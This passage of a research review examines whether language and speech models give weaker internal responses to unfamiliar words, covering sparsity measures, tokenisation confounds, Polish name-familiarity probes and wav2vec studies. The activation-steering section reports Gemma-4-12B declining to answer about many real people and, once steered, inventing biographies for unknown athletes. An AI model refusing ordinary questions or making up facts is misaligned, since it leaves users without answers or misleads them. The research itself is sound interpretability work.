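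The relationship is much weaker across individual problems. Jin and colleagues also used DeepMath-103K, a larger collection with finer difficulty ratings. The correlation between difficulty and the top 5% of energy was 0.13 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.27 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation (the squares of the correlations). For the 7B model, they report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁹, but with 10,000 problems a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce one that small. The trend is therefore real, but the sparsity of a single vector is a poor indicator of how difficult a single problem is, and presumably an even poorer one of whether the model knows a single word.

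Jin and colleagues did use the measure on individual problems, to pick worked examples of similar difficulty for a prompt. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 76.6%, compared with 75.2% for an existing method of choosing examples. The difference of seven problems out of 500 could be due to chance.

The effect is also concentrated at the end of the network. With longer contexts, the middle layers hardly changed while the final layers diverged sharply. Harder mathematics problems produced sparser vectors in the last layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, but slightly less sparse ones at layer 8.

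The model converts the last vector into its prediction, so that vector's sparsity may instead reflect uncertainty about the answer, whatever the cause. All four kinds of difficulty can make an answer less certain, and so can an unfamiliar word. But a very familiar word can also leave the prediction uncertain. For example, thousands of different words could follow *the*.

### Whether sparser means weaker

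Top-k energy doesn't depend on a vector's overall size, so it can't show whether a response is weaker. Jin and colleagues also report the sum or mean of the absolute activations, which fell in several of their tests. But that measure can also fall when the activation is concentrated in fewer entries, even if the vector's length stays the same, so the drop doesn't show that the vector was shorter.

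The largest drop they tabulate comes from a test with Qwen2.5-1.5B, in which they put related, unrelated or random text before a question. In their example, the question is what colour mangoes are on the inside. The related text is a sentence about bananas, the unrelated text is a sentence about the capital of Canada, and the random text is the single word *Promotion*. Averaged over the samples of each kind, the absolute activations added up to 5,067 with related text, 5,072 with unrelated text and 3,689 with random text, which is 27% less than with related text. The share of energy in the top 5% of activations rose from 57% to 76%, so at least part of the drop probably comes from greater concentration.

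Jin and colleagues attribute this to the input being far from the training data. In their example, though, the random text is a common English word, and the same question follows every kind of text. If the other samples are similar, the result may reflect how typical the whole prompt is rather than how familiar a word is. The random text in the example is also shorter than the other two, which could also affect the result.

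The table's figures are also inconsistent. If the top 5% of entries hold 57% of the energy on average, the average effective rank can't be much above 0.5 by the paper's definition, but the table gives 0.67. Reporting the ordinary norm for each prompt would show directly whether the vectors became shorter.

### A model trained from scratch

Jin and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial facts to connect sparsity with familiarity. Each fact links two invented entities by a relation, and some facts follow from others by rules similar to "a parent's brother is an uncle." Because the researchers generated all the data, they knew which facts each model had seen.

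They followed the largest model, which had 1.34 billion parameters, through 5,000 training steps. On a fixed set of training facts, the top 5% of energy changed as follows:

| Stage of training | Top 5% of energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 27.5% | About 10% |
| About 1,300 steps | 31.8% | Above 60% |
| 5,000 steps | 27.8% | About 75% |

The vectors first became sparser and then denser again. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model first picks out a few useful features and later distributes what it has learned over many. They conclude that dense activity is a sign of familiarity.

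However, the vectors were almost equally dense at the start of training, when the model had learned nothing, and at the end, when it knew most of the facts. If words in a trained model followed the same curve, a completely unknown word and a very familiar one could have similarly dense vectors, while a half-learned word would have the sparsest. This is a guess, because the curve describes one model over time, not words with different amounts of training. But it is another reason, besides the brain scans of polyglots, to test several levels of familiarity.

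The researchers also compared facts from the training data with two groups of new facts that followed from the rules. These are the results for the same model after 2,500 steps:

| Test facts | Top 5% of energy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 29.60% | 81% |
| New, from longer rules | 29.75% | 63% |
| New, from shorter rules | 30.11% | 38% |

The order fits the claim, but the differences are small compared with the change during training. They also don't isolate the effect of familiarity, because the larger difference is between two groups of new facts that were both absent from the training data. Jin and colleagues explain that questions based on shorter rules often have several valid answers, which makes them harder, so much of the extra sparsity may come from ambiguity. The smaller difference, between seen and new facts, is better evidence for an effect of familiarity, although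 the new facts were also harder. Smaller models showed no clear pattern.

The mathematical explanation for the experiment doesn't quite match it. In the explanation, weight decay shrinks the activations during the early phase, but the researchers trained the models without weight decay. The explanation also concerns the mean absolute activation rather than Top-k energy, the measure that rose in the experiment. Uniform shrinking would lower the mean without changing Top-k energy.

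Jin and colleagues did not compare languages, and their appendix lists multilingual processing among the areas where the pattern still needs to be verified. If the pattern holds for foreign words, it could lower their mean absolute activation in the last layer even if the norm stayed the same. It would not readily explain the gaps between languages that Sin and colleagues and Yoo and colleagues found in earlier layers, because difficulty had a weak or even reversed effect at similar depths in the models that Jin and colleagues studied.

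## Separating unfamiliarity from spelling, token splitting and difficulty

Jin and colleagues found sparser final-layer vectors on harder tasks, so a model's response to a word can depend on the task. A fair test of unfamiliarity therefore has to vary how familiar a word is to the model while keeping the task, the spelling and the number of tokens as constant as possible. Nobody appears to have published a test of foreign vocabulary with all these controls, but most parts of such a test exist separately.

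### A procedure for testing single words

A researcher who wants to know whether *vellam* gets a weak response because the model doesn't know it could proceed as follows:

1. Collect words at several levels of familiarity in each language. Ask the model to define or translate each one several times, and use its answers to label the word as known or unknown.
2. Match the known and unknown words for script, number of letters, number of tokens and part of speech.
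3. Put every word in the same place in the same sentence, with the same text before and after it.
4. Record activations at the last token of the word, and again at a later token that all the prompts share.
5. Calculate the norm and a measure of sparsity separately at each layer.
6. Compare known with unknown words within each language before comparing languages.

The labels should come from the model because word-frequency lists describe a language rather than the model's training data. The lists are still useful for finding candidates. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) used frequencies from an outside source to vary how common the words in its test sentences were. All the base models it tested gave lower probabilities to sentences with rarer words.

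That result also points to a problem, because rare words are less expected as well as less familiar. To separate the two, the researcher can record the probability the model gave each word just before reading it, then compare known and unknown words that were equally unexpected.

### Matching the words and the sentences

Comparing English with Malayalam in its own script changes both the language and the script. Writing the Malayalam in Latin letters, as in *vellam*, removes the difference in script, but Malayalam may be unusual in that form. Serbian allows a better test because people ordinarily write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. If the same Serbian words get different responses in the two scripts, their meaning can't be the reason, though the model may have seen one spelling more often.

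**Word length.** Longer words tend to be rarer and to need more tokens. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) reused pairs of invented Italian words from an earlier experiment by Gatti and colleagues. They had matched the words in each pair for number of letters and for Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another. The invented words came from Wuggy, a program that generates strings that follow a chosen language's spelling patterns.

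Norms depend strongly on a token's position in the prompt, especially at the first token in Llama and Qwen models, according to *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026). Starting every prompt with the same text controls for the first-token effect but not for position differences later in the prompt. If a word starts at position 10, a one-token word also ends there, while a five-token word ends at position 14. Adding four neutral tokens before the one-token word makes both end at position 14.

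**Meaning.** Translation pairs keep meaning constant between languages, but not between known and unknown words within one language. That comparison needs many pairs of words that fit the same sentence equally well. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026) used pairs such as *winter* and *prison* after "The residents dislike the". The words in each pair had similar lengths and English frequencies, and the sentence made neither word easy to predict.

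A foreign word is out of place in an English sentence even if it is familiar to the model. The sentence can also change how the model interprets the word. *Multilingual LLMs Struggle to Link Orthography and Semantics in Bilingual Word Processing* (2025) found that models often gave Spanish, German and French words English meanings, as if German *Gift* (poison) meant a present. A test should therefore place each word in both an English sentence and one in its own language. If familiarity determines the response, familiar words should produce a stronger response than unfamiliar ones in both sentences. If the language mismatch weakens the response, *bonjour* should produce a stronger response in a French sentence than in an English one.

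### When one word is one token and its translation is five

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *water* is one token with a mean activation of 10, and that *vellam* in Malayalam script is five tokens with mean activations of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 10. Whether the response to *vellam* looks weaker depends on how the researcher combines its tokens.

| Summary | *water* | *vellam* | Conclusion about *vellam* |
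|---|---|---|---|
| Mean over tokens | 10 | 6.8 | 32% weaker |
| Sum over tokens | 10 | 34 | 3.4 times as strong |
| Last token only | 10 | 10 | No difference |

The last token is usually the best choice, because it is the first point where the model has the whole word. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested how much this matters in Llama 2 7B in *From Tokens to Words*. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by swapping tokens between them, keeping typical endings such as *ing* at the end. A simple classifier using the activations at the last token told words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy, compared with 61% at the second-to-last token and 50% for guessing.

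Their nonwords are also a useful control because they consist of the same fragments as the real words, so unfamiliar fragments can't explain a difference between the two groups. But the classifier's mistakes suggest that it detected a mixture of familiarity and form. It tended to classify rare words, such as *Unitarianism*, as nonwords, and word-like nonwords, such as *nonwith*, as real words. Its accuracy also doesn't show which group had the stronger activations.

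The most direct way to study splitting is to give a model the same word both whole and in pieces. For *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) did this with 8,933 English words that Llama 2 7B normally receives as single tokens. Near the end of the network, they compared the vector at the last piece with the vector for the whole word. When the words were split after *fo*, the cosine similarity was 0.94 for *folder* but 0.51 for *food*.

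A bad split can make a very common word unrecognisable to a model. When Busigin and Pinter split *advanced* into *advance* and *d*, the model's predictions for what came next included *raft* and *iet*, as if the *d* had started a new word such as *draft* or *diet*. A foreign word that the model has seen many times could fail in the same way, and the weak response would then be due to the split rather than a lack of exposure.

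Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so these results don't show whether splitting weakens the response. The same materials could be used to test this. If splitting English words into five pieces lowered the norm at the last piece by 10%, and five-token Malayalam words had a norm 25% below that of one-token English words, splitting could account for 10 of the 25 points. Yoo and colleagues don't control for splitting this way in their correlation between norm and web share.

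This estimate would be rough. It might exaggerate the effect of splitting, because the model has rarely seen English words in these artificial pieces, whereas the tokenizer always splits a given Malayalam word in much the same way. The method also can't test *vellam* itself if the tokenizer has no single token for it.

Splitting also affects when the model recognises a word. In Llama 2 7B, the last token had most of the information needed to reconstruct the word by layer 2 for a two-piece word, but not until layer 6 for a six-piece word. Some older types of model needed 5 to 10 layers even for short words. A comparison at layer 3 could therefore compare a complete word with one that the model is still putting together.

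Even the probability a model gives a word depends on how the word is split into tokens. *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias* (2025) estimates that models with 850 million parameters give a piece of text about 2.7 times less probability if the vocabulary has no single token for it. Two words that look equally unexpected may therefore differ in familiarity if only one of them is split.

### Six types of word

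The table below lists what each explanation predicts for a model trained mostly on English, with some French and no Faroese. The predictions are for words that are all in Latin letters, have the same number of tokens and appear in the same English sentence. The last column uses the simplest version of the training-data explanation, in which the response depends on how common the word's language is in the training data and not on the particular word.

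| Type of word | Example | Familiarity | In-distribution processing | Similarity of form | Training-data distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common native word | *summer* | Strong | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Rare native word | *snath* (the handle of a scythe) | Weak | Medium | Strong | Strong |
| Native-looking pseudoword | *grelt* | Weak | Medium | Strong | No clear prediction |
| Well-known foreign word | *bonjour* | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium |
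| Cognate from an untrained language | *summar* (Faroese for summer) | Weak | Medium | Strong | Weak |
| Unrelated word from an untrained language | *hestur* (Faroese for horse) | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak |

No single row separates all four explanations, but some comparisons do much of the work:

- ***Bonjour* and *grelt*.** Familiarity predicts a stronger response to *bonjour*, and similarity of form predicts a stronger response to *grelt*. This is the most useful pair because the predictions are opposite.
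- ***Summer* and *snath*.** Both are English words with ordinary English spelling, so neither form nor training share predicts a gap. Familiarity does, but so does in-distribution processing, because *snath* is less expected.
- ***Summar* and *hestur*.** The model should know neither word, and both are Faroese. A stronger response to *summar* would point to its form, or to how typical that form makes the input.
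- ***Bonjour* and a rare French word.** This comparison keeps the language constant. If the two words are equally unexpected and equally French in spelling, a gap is good evidence for familiarity.
- **The same word in two sentences.** Moving *bonjour* from an English sentence to a French one changes how typical the input is but not how familiar the word is. Only in-distribution processing clearly predicts a change.

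People are most likely to compare *hestur* with *summer*, but this comparison is the least informative because all four explanations (unfamiliarity, spelling, token splitting and difficulty) predict the same result.

The researcher also has to check that each word belongs in its row. The pseudoword *blick*, for example, is the German word for a glance, so it may be familiar to a model trained on some German. *Hestur* is also Icelandic for horse. Asking the model what the words mean would catch some of these cases.

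Cognates with identical spelling need particular care. Škrjanec and colleagues trained small models on text that was 75% Dutch and 25% English. Some models used a single embedding for a word that exists in both languages, and others used a separate one for each language. With shared embeddings, cognates such as *winter* were easier to predict than matched control words, and so were false friends such as *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. With separate embeddings, neither type was reliably easier to predict than the controls.

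The benefit therefore didn't require a shared meaning. Škrjanec and colleagues attribute it mainly to frequency, since a shared embedding is trained on both languages. They measured predictability, not activations, but their result is a reason to use *summar* instead of a cognate spelled exactly like the English word, because that cognate would be a familiar token.

*Summar* may still share a token with *summer*. In *False Friends Are Not Foes*, Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues (2025) found that sharing tokens of any kind between two languages helped a model's embeddings capture relationships in meaning across the languages. A pseudoword such as *summol* is another good control if it starts with the same token. If it gets as strong a response as *summar*, the shared token may be enough to explain both responses.

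It is also unclear whether similarity of form should mean similar letters or similar tokens. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues used, 60 Italian speakers chose which of two pseudowords was closer in meaning to a real word. A simple model that represents words by their letter sequences matched the speakers' choices 66.3% of the time. Five large language models matched them 48.5% to 58.8% of the time, and only one of these results was reliably better than chance.

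The large models may be less sensitive to spelling because their tokens often cut across meaningful parts of words. GPT-4o's tokenizer splits the pseudoword *mesetta* into *mes* and *etta*, which is a real Italian ending that means "small". It splits *silargloipe* into four tokens that give no similar clue to meaning. Researchers should therefore record which tokens a pseudoword contains, as well as how much it looks like a real word.

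### Famous, obscure and invented Polish names

The closest published work is about names rather than foreign words. In *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Brzezinka gave four Polish-language models short questions about athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Each category had 42 famous names, 42 real but obscure names and 42 invented ones. All the questions and names were Polish, so the study varied familiarity without changing the language.

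Brzezinka recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, after an instruction to answer in one sentence. Because this token was the same in every prompt, differences between names couldn't come from recording activations at different tokens.

The study's main measure is dispersion, which describes how widely activity spreads over the feed-forward units in a layer. It starts by squaring each unit's activation and dividing by the sum of all the squares, which gives shares p₁, p₂ and so on. There are two versions:

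inverse participation ratio = p₁² + p₂² + …

entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

For activations of (2, 2, 2, 2), each share is 0.25, so the ratio is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. For (4, 0, 0, 0), the ratio is 1 and the entropy is 0. Like Top-k energy, dispersion does not depend on overall scale, so it does not measure response strength. Before calculating dispersion, Brzezinka capped the highest 1% of values to stop a few massive activations from dominating the result.

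The results are AUC scores (also called AUROC), where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the groups don't overlap. The table gives the scores for athletes, using each model's best layer for dispersion. The two smaller models share one tokenizer and the two larger ones share another, so the score for token count depends on the pair of models.

| Groups compared | Dispersion | Token count, smaller models | Token count, larger models |
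|---|---|---|---|
| Famous and invented | 0.95–0.98 | 0.681 | 0.612 |
| Famous and obscure | 0.97–1.00 | 0.694 | 0.518 |
| Obscure and invented | 0.70–0.82 | 0.515 | 0.638 |

The comparison between famous and obscure names is the most useful because all the names are real. In the two larger models, token count hardly distinguished the two groups, but dispersion separated them with scores of 1.00 and 0.97. Token splitting therefore can't explain the result.

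If dispersion depended only on familiarity, it would barely separate obscure names from invented ones, since both should be unfamiliar to the models. The scores of 0.70 to 0.82 suggest that the form of the invented names also has some effect, unless the obscure names are slightly familiar to the models. The lowest score may result only from choosing the best layer, which can produce about 0.70 even when the labels are random.

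Dispersion at a fixed layer can also depend heavily on how values are capped. In the smallest model, entropy at layer 22 separated famous from invented athletes almost perfectly with the usual cap. When Brzezinka capped the highest 5% of values instead, the separation score at that layer fell to 0.51, although another layer still reached 0.91.

Brzezinka treats widely spread activity as the sign of an unfamiliar name, whereas Jin and colleagues associate unfamiliar input with concentrated activity. The studies measured different vectors, since Brzezinka used feed-forward units at many layers and Jin and colleagues used the residual stream after the last layer. Still, a researcher can't assume that unfamiliar words always change sparsity in the same direction.

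Brzezinka repeated the test with two Gemma-4 models, which are multilingual but have no special focus on Polish. Dispersion still separated famous from invented names well for cities and writers (0.92 to 1.00), but less well for athletes and musicians (0.66 to 0.87), many of whom are famous mainly in Poland. The names were the same as before, so their spelling can't easily explain the weaker separation in Gemma-4, though the different tokenizers might have contributed.

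### Popularity in twelve models

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka went beyond the three groups and used 1,200 real Polish names from ten levels of popularity, based on page views on Polish Wikipedia, along with 240 invented names. Token counts were matched so closely that they gave an AUC of only 0.50 to 0.57. For each of twelve models, Brzezinka trained a probe to separate the most popular names from the invented ones, then checked whether its scores followed popularity among the real names.

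The average correlation was between 0.28 and 0.57 in the seven models with extensive training on Polish, but at most 0.11 in the five Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models. Size made little difference in Qwen3, where the correlation was 0.08 with 1.7 billion parameters and 0.11 with 14 billion. The correlation rose after further Polish training in two models whose tokenizers were unchanged, which also suggests that exposure to Polish increases it.

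The probes for the largest Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models separated real names from invented ones with AUCs of 0.87 and 0.86. A classifier given only the names' letters, and no activations, reached 0.786. Spelling could therefore explain much of the separation, though probably not all. A score that rises with popularity among real names is better evidence of familiarity than one that only separates real names from invented ones.

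Brzezinka tested the effect of the question's language on an earlier set of names by replacing Polish questions with English ones and leaving the names unchanged. Probes trained with questions in one language kept 96% to 101% of their AUC in the other. When the names were also new to the probe, the Bielik models kept 98% to 100%, but the two Gemma-4 models kept only 74% to 93%. A probe for foreign words should therefore be tested on new words as well as new sentences.

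### Changing the model's familiarity signal

Brzezinka then tested whether changing the activations would change the model's behaviour, using Gemma-4-12B because it sometimes declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people. At layer 30, Brzezinka subtracted the average vector for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. The difference is a familiarity direction, pointing from unfamiliar names towards familiar ones. Brzezinka added a multiple of this direction to the residual stream at that layer while the model generated its answers.

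The unmodified model declined to answer questions about 24% of the famous athletes. A strong push towards "unfamiliar" raised this to 100%. A weaker push towards "familiar" lowered the rate for the obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies for them instead.

The strong push was about 39% as long as the original vector, and the weaker one about 13%. Random pushes of equal length never made the model decline in Polish, and at the highest strengths they produced only broken text. The effect therefore depended on the direction of the push, not just its size. A 39% push at right angles to the original vector increases the norm by only about 7%, whichever way it points, so a researcher could not use the norm alone to tell a push towards "unfamiliar" from a random one.

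### Why this is better evidence than raw strength

Any of the confounds above could cause a weak activation, and its strength alone doesn't show which one did. A probe can be tested more specifically. If it measures familiarity, it should work on new words and in new sentences, do better than token counts or spelling alone, and give higher scores to better-known words within one language. An intervention adds evidence that the pattern the researcher found can affect what the model does.

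Neither method rules out other explanations. A probe learns any difference between its training groups, and famous names may differ from invented ones in spelling as well as familiarity. Brzezinka's direction has the same problem because it contrasts famous names with a group that mixes obscure and invented ones. The intervention also acted throughout the answer, so it doesn't show that the model normally uses this direction to decide whether to answer. It covered one model and one category of names, and it tested the direction on the same names used to find it. In a separate check without any intervention, though, a direction based on some of the names separated the others about equally well.

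Models can also decline to answer for reasons other than unfamiliarity. On the larger set of names, Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for cities. Some of this difference probably comes from caution about biographies.

Names also differ from foreign vocabulary because a model that hasn't learned an obscure athlete's name probably hasn't learned about the athlete either, whereas a model that hasn't learned the word *vellam* has still learned what water is. The model might infer the word's meaning from the sentence, or process it as a label for something familiar. Neither of Brzezinka's studies tests this or reports whether unfamiliar names produce a lower norm.

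To extend the method to vocabulary, a researcher could train a probe on known and unknown English words matched for spelling and token count, then apply it unchanged to French words. If it gave high scores to *bonjour* and low scores to French words that the model can't define, it would probably be detecting familiarity. The researcher could then check whether the norm falls with the probe's score among French words with the same number of tokens. Finally, they could intervene by pushing the model's activations towards "unfamiliar" while asking it what *bonjour* means.

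## Separating familiarity from acoustic similarity in speech models

A model that takes speech as input has no tokenizer and no script, which removes two of the confounds in text. But a word that is missing from the training data can still sound much like words that are in it. For example, *vellam* sounds close to *vellum*, although English lacks the l-sound in *vellam*. If a speech model trained on English responded strongly to *vellam*, the reason could be this resemblance rather than familiarity with the word.

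### From sound to vectors

Many recent studies use wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from recordings without transcripts. Millet, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) describe how it works in *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain*. The input is 16,000 numbers for each second of sound. Seven convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every moment, turn these numbers into one vector about every 20 milliseconds. Twelve transformer layers then add information from the surrounding sound to each vector. During training, the network has to identify hidden stretches of the recording by choosing from a set of candidates.

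A word that lasts half a second produces about 25 vectors, and researchers usually average them. They can instead train an encoder that turns a spoken word of any length into a single fixed-size vector, called an acoustic word embedding. This embedding describes how the word sounds, not what it means. Two recordings of the same word should get similar embeddings even if the speakers differ.

### Four kinds of measurement

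Studies of speech models measure four different things. The table shows what would happen to each if all the vectors for foreign words became half as long and nothing else changed.

| Property | Typical measure | Effect of halving the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Response strength | Norm or mean absolute activation | Falls by half |
| Decodability | Accuracy of a probe | None, if the researcher retrains the probe |
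| Discrimination | Errors in an ABX test | None |
| Similarity of geometry | Representational similarity analysis | None |

In an ABX test, A and X are recordings of the same word, sound or speaker, and B is a recording of a different one. The answer is correct if the vector for X is closer to the vector for A than to the vector for B. Random guessing gives a 50% error rate.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares two sets of vectors for the same words. It measures the distance between every pair of words in each set and correlates the two lists of distances. If the distances between three pairs of words are 1, 2 and 4 in one network and 2, 4 and 8 in another, the correlation is 1, although the distances in the second network are twice as large.

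The main studies below measure decodability, discrimination and geometry. These measures can show whether a network processes foreign words differently and whether resemblance in sound is enough to cause the difference, but they can't show that foreign words get a weak response. Research on individual units is still uncommon. *Generation-Step-Aware Framework for Cross-Modal Representation and Control in Multilingual Speech-Text Models* (2026) describes neuron-level evaluations of such models as scarce.

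### Native and non-native views of the same words

In *How Familiar Does That Sound?*, Abdullah, Zaitova and colleagues (2021) trained separate word encoders on Czech, Polish, Russian, Bulgarian, Brazilian Portuguese, French and German, using about 32,000 recorded words per language, from 42 speakers. They gave the same new recordings to two encoders. For Polish words, for example, the Polish encoder produced a native view and the German encoder a non-native one.

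To compare the views, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. If X and Y hold the two sets of vectors, with one row per word and each column's mean subtracted, the linear version is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Doubling every vector in Y multiplies both the top and the bottom by 4, so CKA stays the same. A non-native view could consist of much smaller activations without any effect on the result.

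The researchers repeated the experiment with three training tasks:

| Training task | Most similar views | Least similar views |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the word's sequence of speech sounds | 0.748 (Russian words, Bulgarian encoder) | 0.622 (Polish words, German encoder) |
| Reconstruct another recording of the word | 0.763 (Bulgarian words, Russian encoder) | 0.649 (German words, Bulgarian encoder) |
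| Place recordings of the same word closer together than recordings of different words | 0.269 (Polish or Portuguese words, Russian encoder) | 0.170 (Bulgarian words, German encoder) |

With the first two tasks, the four Slavic languages formed their own group. Shared ancestry only partly explains the similarities between encoders. Portuguese is related to French, but the Slavic encoders' representations of Portuguese words were mostly closer to the Portuguese encoder's than the French encoder's were. Abdullah and colleagues point out that Portuguese shares several frequent sounds with Slavic languages, such as *sh* and a dark *l*.

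This is good evidence that similarity in sound affects how a network represents foreign words. It doesn't completely rule out familiarity, because related languages also share words. The Czech and Polish words for water, *voda* and *woda*, sound almost the same, so a Czech encoder may have learned a word very close to the Polish one.

The training task mattered about as much as the language. Two native encoders trained on the same language, one with each of the first two tasks, produced representations with an average similarity of 0.721, slightly lower than the similarity between the Russian and Bulgarian encoders for Russian words. With the third task, the Slavic languages no longer grouped together. A difference between a native and a non-native network is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much two native networks differ.

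### Mixed exposure to English and Russian

Exposure to a language can also vary by degrees. In *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing*, Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues (2021) trained one kind of encoder on different mixtures of two languages, keeping the total amount of training data the same.

English speakers who are learning Russian confuse words such as *moloko* (milk) and *molotok* (hammer). One theory is that learners store an imprecise record of how each word sounds. The researchers asked whether imprecise hearing could be enough to explain the confusion. Their encoder learns only to reconstruct one recording of a word from another, without being given a list of speech sounds or the word's meaning.

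The training data was 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% Russian, and the rest was English. An ABX test then used Russian words that differed by one to four speech sounds. Errors fell as the share of Russian rose, and this effect was largest for words that differed by only one sound. The learners in the original experiment showed the same two patterns.

A similar test with Japanese and English suggests that even a little exposure can make a difference. The test used pairs of words that differ only in *r* and *l*, like *rock* and *lock*. An encoder trained only on Japanese had a 25.5% error rate. Replacing 10% of its training data with English reduced this to 18.6%.

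A network can therefore process a language's words less accurately because it has little experience with the language's sounds, even if it has no vocabulary in the usual sense. But the experiment doesn't fully separate sounds from words. The encoder learned from pairs of recordings of the same word, so more Russian meant more experience with both. To isolate familiarity, a researcher could keep the amount of Russian constant and change only how often *moloko* occurs in it.

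Matusevych and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a word's language from its embedding. Its accuracy was between 80.3% and 86.5%, depending on the mixture. The Russian words that such a classifier misclassifies as English would be useful test items, because they are foreign words whose embeddings resemble those of English words.

### Recognising voices in a foreign language

People are usually better at telling speakers apart in their native language than in an unfamiliar one, which psychologists call the language familiarity effect. One explanation is that listeners know the sounds of their language well enough to notice what is unusual about a voice. Another is that understanding the words helps.

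de Seyssel, Wisniewski and Dupoux (2022), in *Is the Language Familiarity Effect gradual?*, simulated the effect with a method that can't recognise words. It first learns which sounds are common in the training language. It then summarises a whole utterance in a single vector, called an i-vector, that describes how the utterance's mix of sounds differs from what is typical. Apart from very brief changes in the sound, an i-vector contains nothing about the order in which sounds occur.

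For each pair of languages, the researchers trained one model per language and tested both models on both languages. A and X were utterances by the same speaker, and B was by someone else. The size of the effect is

effect = (errors in the unfamiliar language − errors in the familiar language) / errors in the familiar language × 100%

If a model has an error rate of 10% in the language it was trained on and 12% in the other, the effect is a 20% relative increase in errors. Averaging over both models and both languages keeps clearer recordings in one language from creating an effect.

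The effect was 19.2% for English and Finnish, and 10.8% for English and German, which sound more alike. When Finnish or German speakers read the English sentences, the effect disappeared. Their accents made the English speech more like their native language, which again suggests that the effect comes from how the speech sounds.

A second experiment covered all 36 pairs of nine languages. The average effect was 6.1% when both languages were Indo-European and 21.5% when they came from different families. (The paper's text swaps these two averages, but its results table shows the correct groups.) The difference depends heavily on Kinyarwanda, one of only two non-Indo-European languages tested. Without its eight pairs, the cross-family average falls to 14.0%.

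The simulation shows that apparent familiarity with a language can arise without any knowledge of its words. It measured errors in recognising speakers, so it doesn't show whether the unfamiliar language produced smaller i-vectors.

Later studies of voices use larger networks. *Evaluating Speaker Identity Coding in Self-supervised Models and Humans* (2024) trained classifiers to recognise speakers in one language and tested them in another. For wav2vec 2.0 and two similar networks, switching languages made the most difference in the final layers. But this test measures the effect of the switch on the classifier, not the network's familiarity with either language.

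In *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) used the same ten women for Cantonese and English, so the speakers did not differ between languages. All ten had spoken both languages since early childhood. Eighteen networks designed to recognise speakers gave two phrases by the same woman an average similarity of 0.78, and phrases by different women 0.60. The gap between same-speaker and different-speaker similarity was 0.21 when both phrases were in English, 0.19 when both were in Cantonese, and 0.16 when one was in each language.

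About nine hours of further training on Cantonese did not widen the gap for Cantonese phrases. In an earlier experiment with the same recordings, English speakers who knew no Cantonese gave much the same ratings as bilinguals. The language familiarity effect may therefore be weak or absent when the speakers are the same and the phrases are short. But each phrase lasted less than two seconds, and nine hours is little compared with the networks' earlier training.

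### Wav2vec 2.0 models trained on different languages

If a network's training language affects only how well it captures the raw sound, the difference should appear in the first layers. *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models* (de la Fuente and Jurafsky, 2024) tested this with an English and a Mandarin wav2vec 2.0 model, each trained on about 960 hours of speech. The study used probes to decode English stress, English emphasis within a phrase, and Mandarin tone.

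The two models performed about equally after the convolutional layers, but in the transformer layers each became better than the other at decoding features of its own training language. Both still tracked voice pitch about equally well, even though pitch is an important cue for all three features. The native advantage therefore comes from using context rather than from a more accurate record of the sound. *Word stress in self-supervised speech models* (2025) found a similar pattern. Stress probes that used the network's layers depended clearly on the language, while those that used acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness depended on it only moderately.

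Gubian, Krehan and colleagues compared more languages in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025). They tested models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, along with an untrained one, on those four languages and Thai. Probes decoded individual speech sounds and tones better when the training and test languages matched. This advantage was small in most cases and appeared around layers 4 to 6 of 12. Matching languages gave no advantage in recognising speakers.

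The Vietnamese model had the largest advantage, but it was trained on 13,000 hours of speech, compared with 960 for the English model. The additional data could explain part of that advantage.

de Heer Kloots, Mohebbi and colleagues (2025), in *What do self-supervised speech models know about Dutch?*, found a clearer advantage. They compared four wav2vec 2.0 models on Dutch sounds and words, and then trained each one further to transcribe Dutch. The table gives the resulting word error rates on read speech.

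| Original training data | Total hours | Hours of Dutch | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 831 | 831 | 10.4% |
| 23 European languages | 100,000 | 4,500 | 12.7% |
| English | 960 | None | 21.5% |
| Sounds other than speech | 600 | None | 43.5% |

The English model made half as many errors as the one trained on other sounds, although neither had received any Dutch before the final training. Experience with one language evidently helps a network process another. The multilingual model had received more than five times as much Dutch as the Dutch model but performed worse, so the amount of exposure alone doesn't determine performance. Dutch made up only 4.5% of the multilingual data, which came from parliamentary debates, while the Dutch model's data included conversations and audiobooks.

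### Whether the methods explain the different results

De Heer Kloots and colleagues found a clear Dutch advantage when they trained probes to identify speech sounds, but a less clear one in an ABX test. They suggest that information specific to Dutch occupies a small part of the vector, which a probe can detect but which may have little effect on the overall distances compared in an ABX test.

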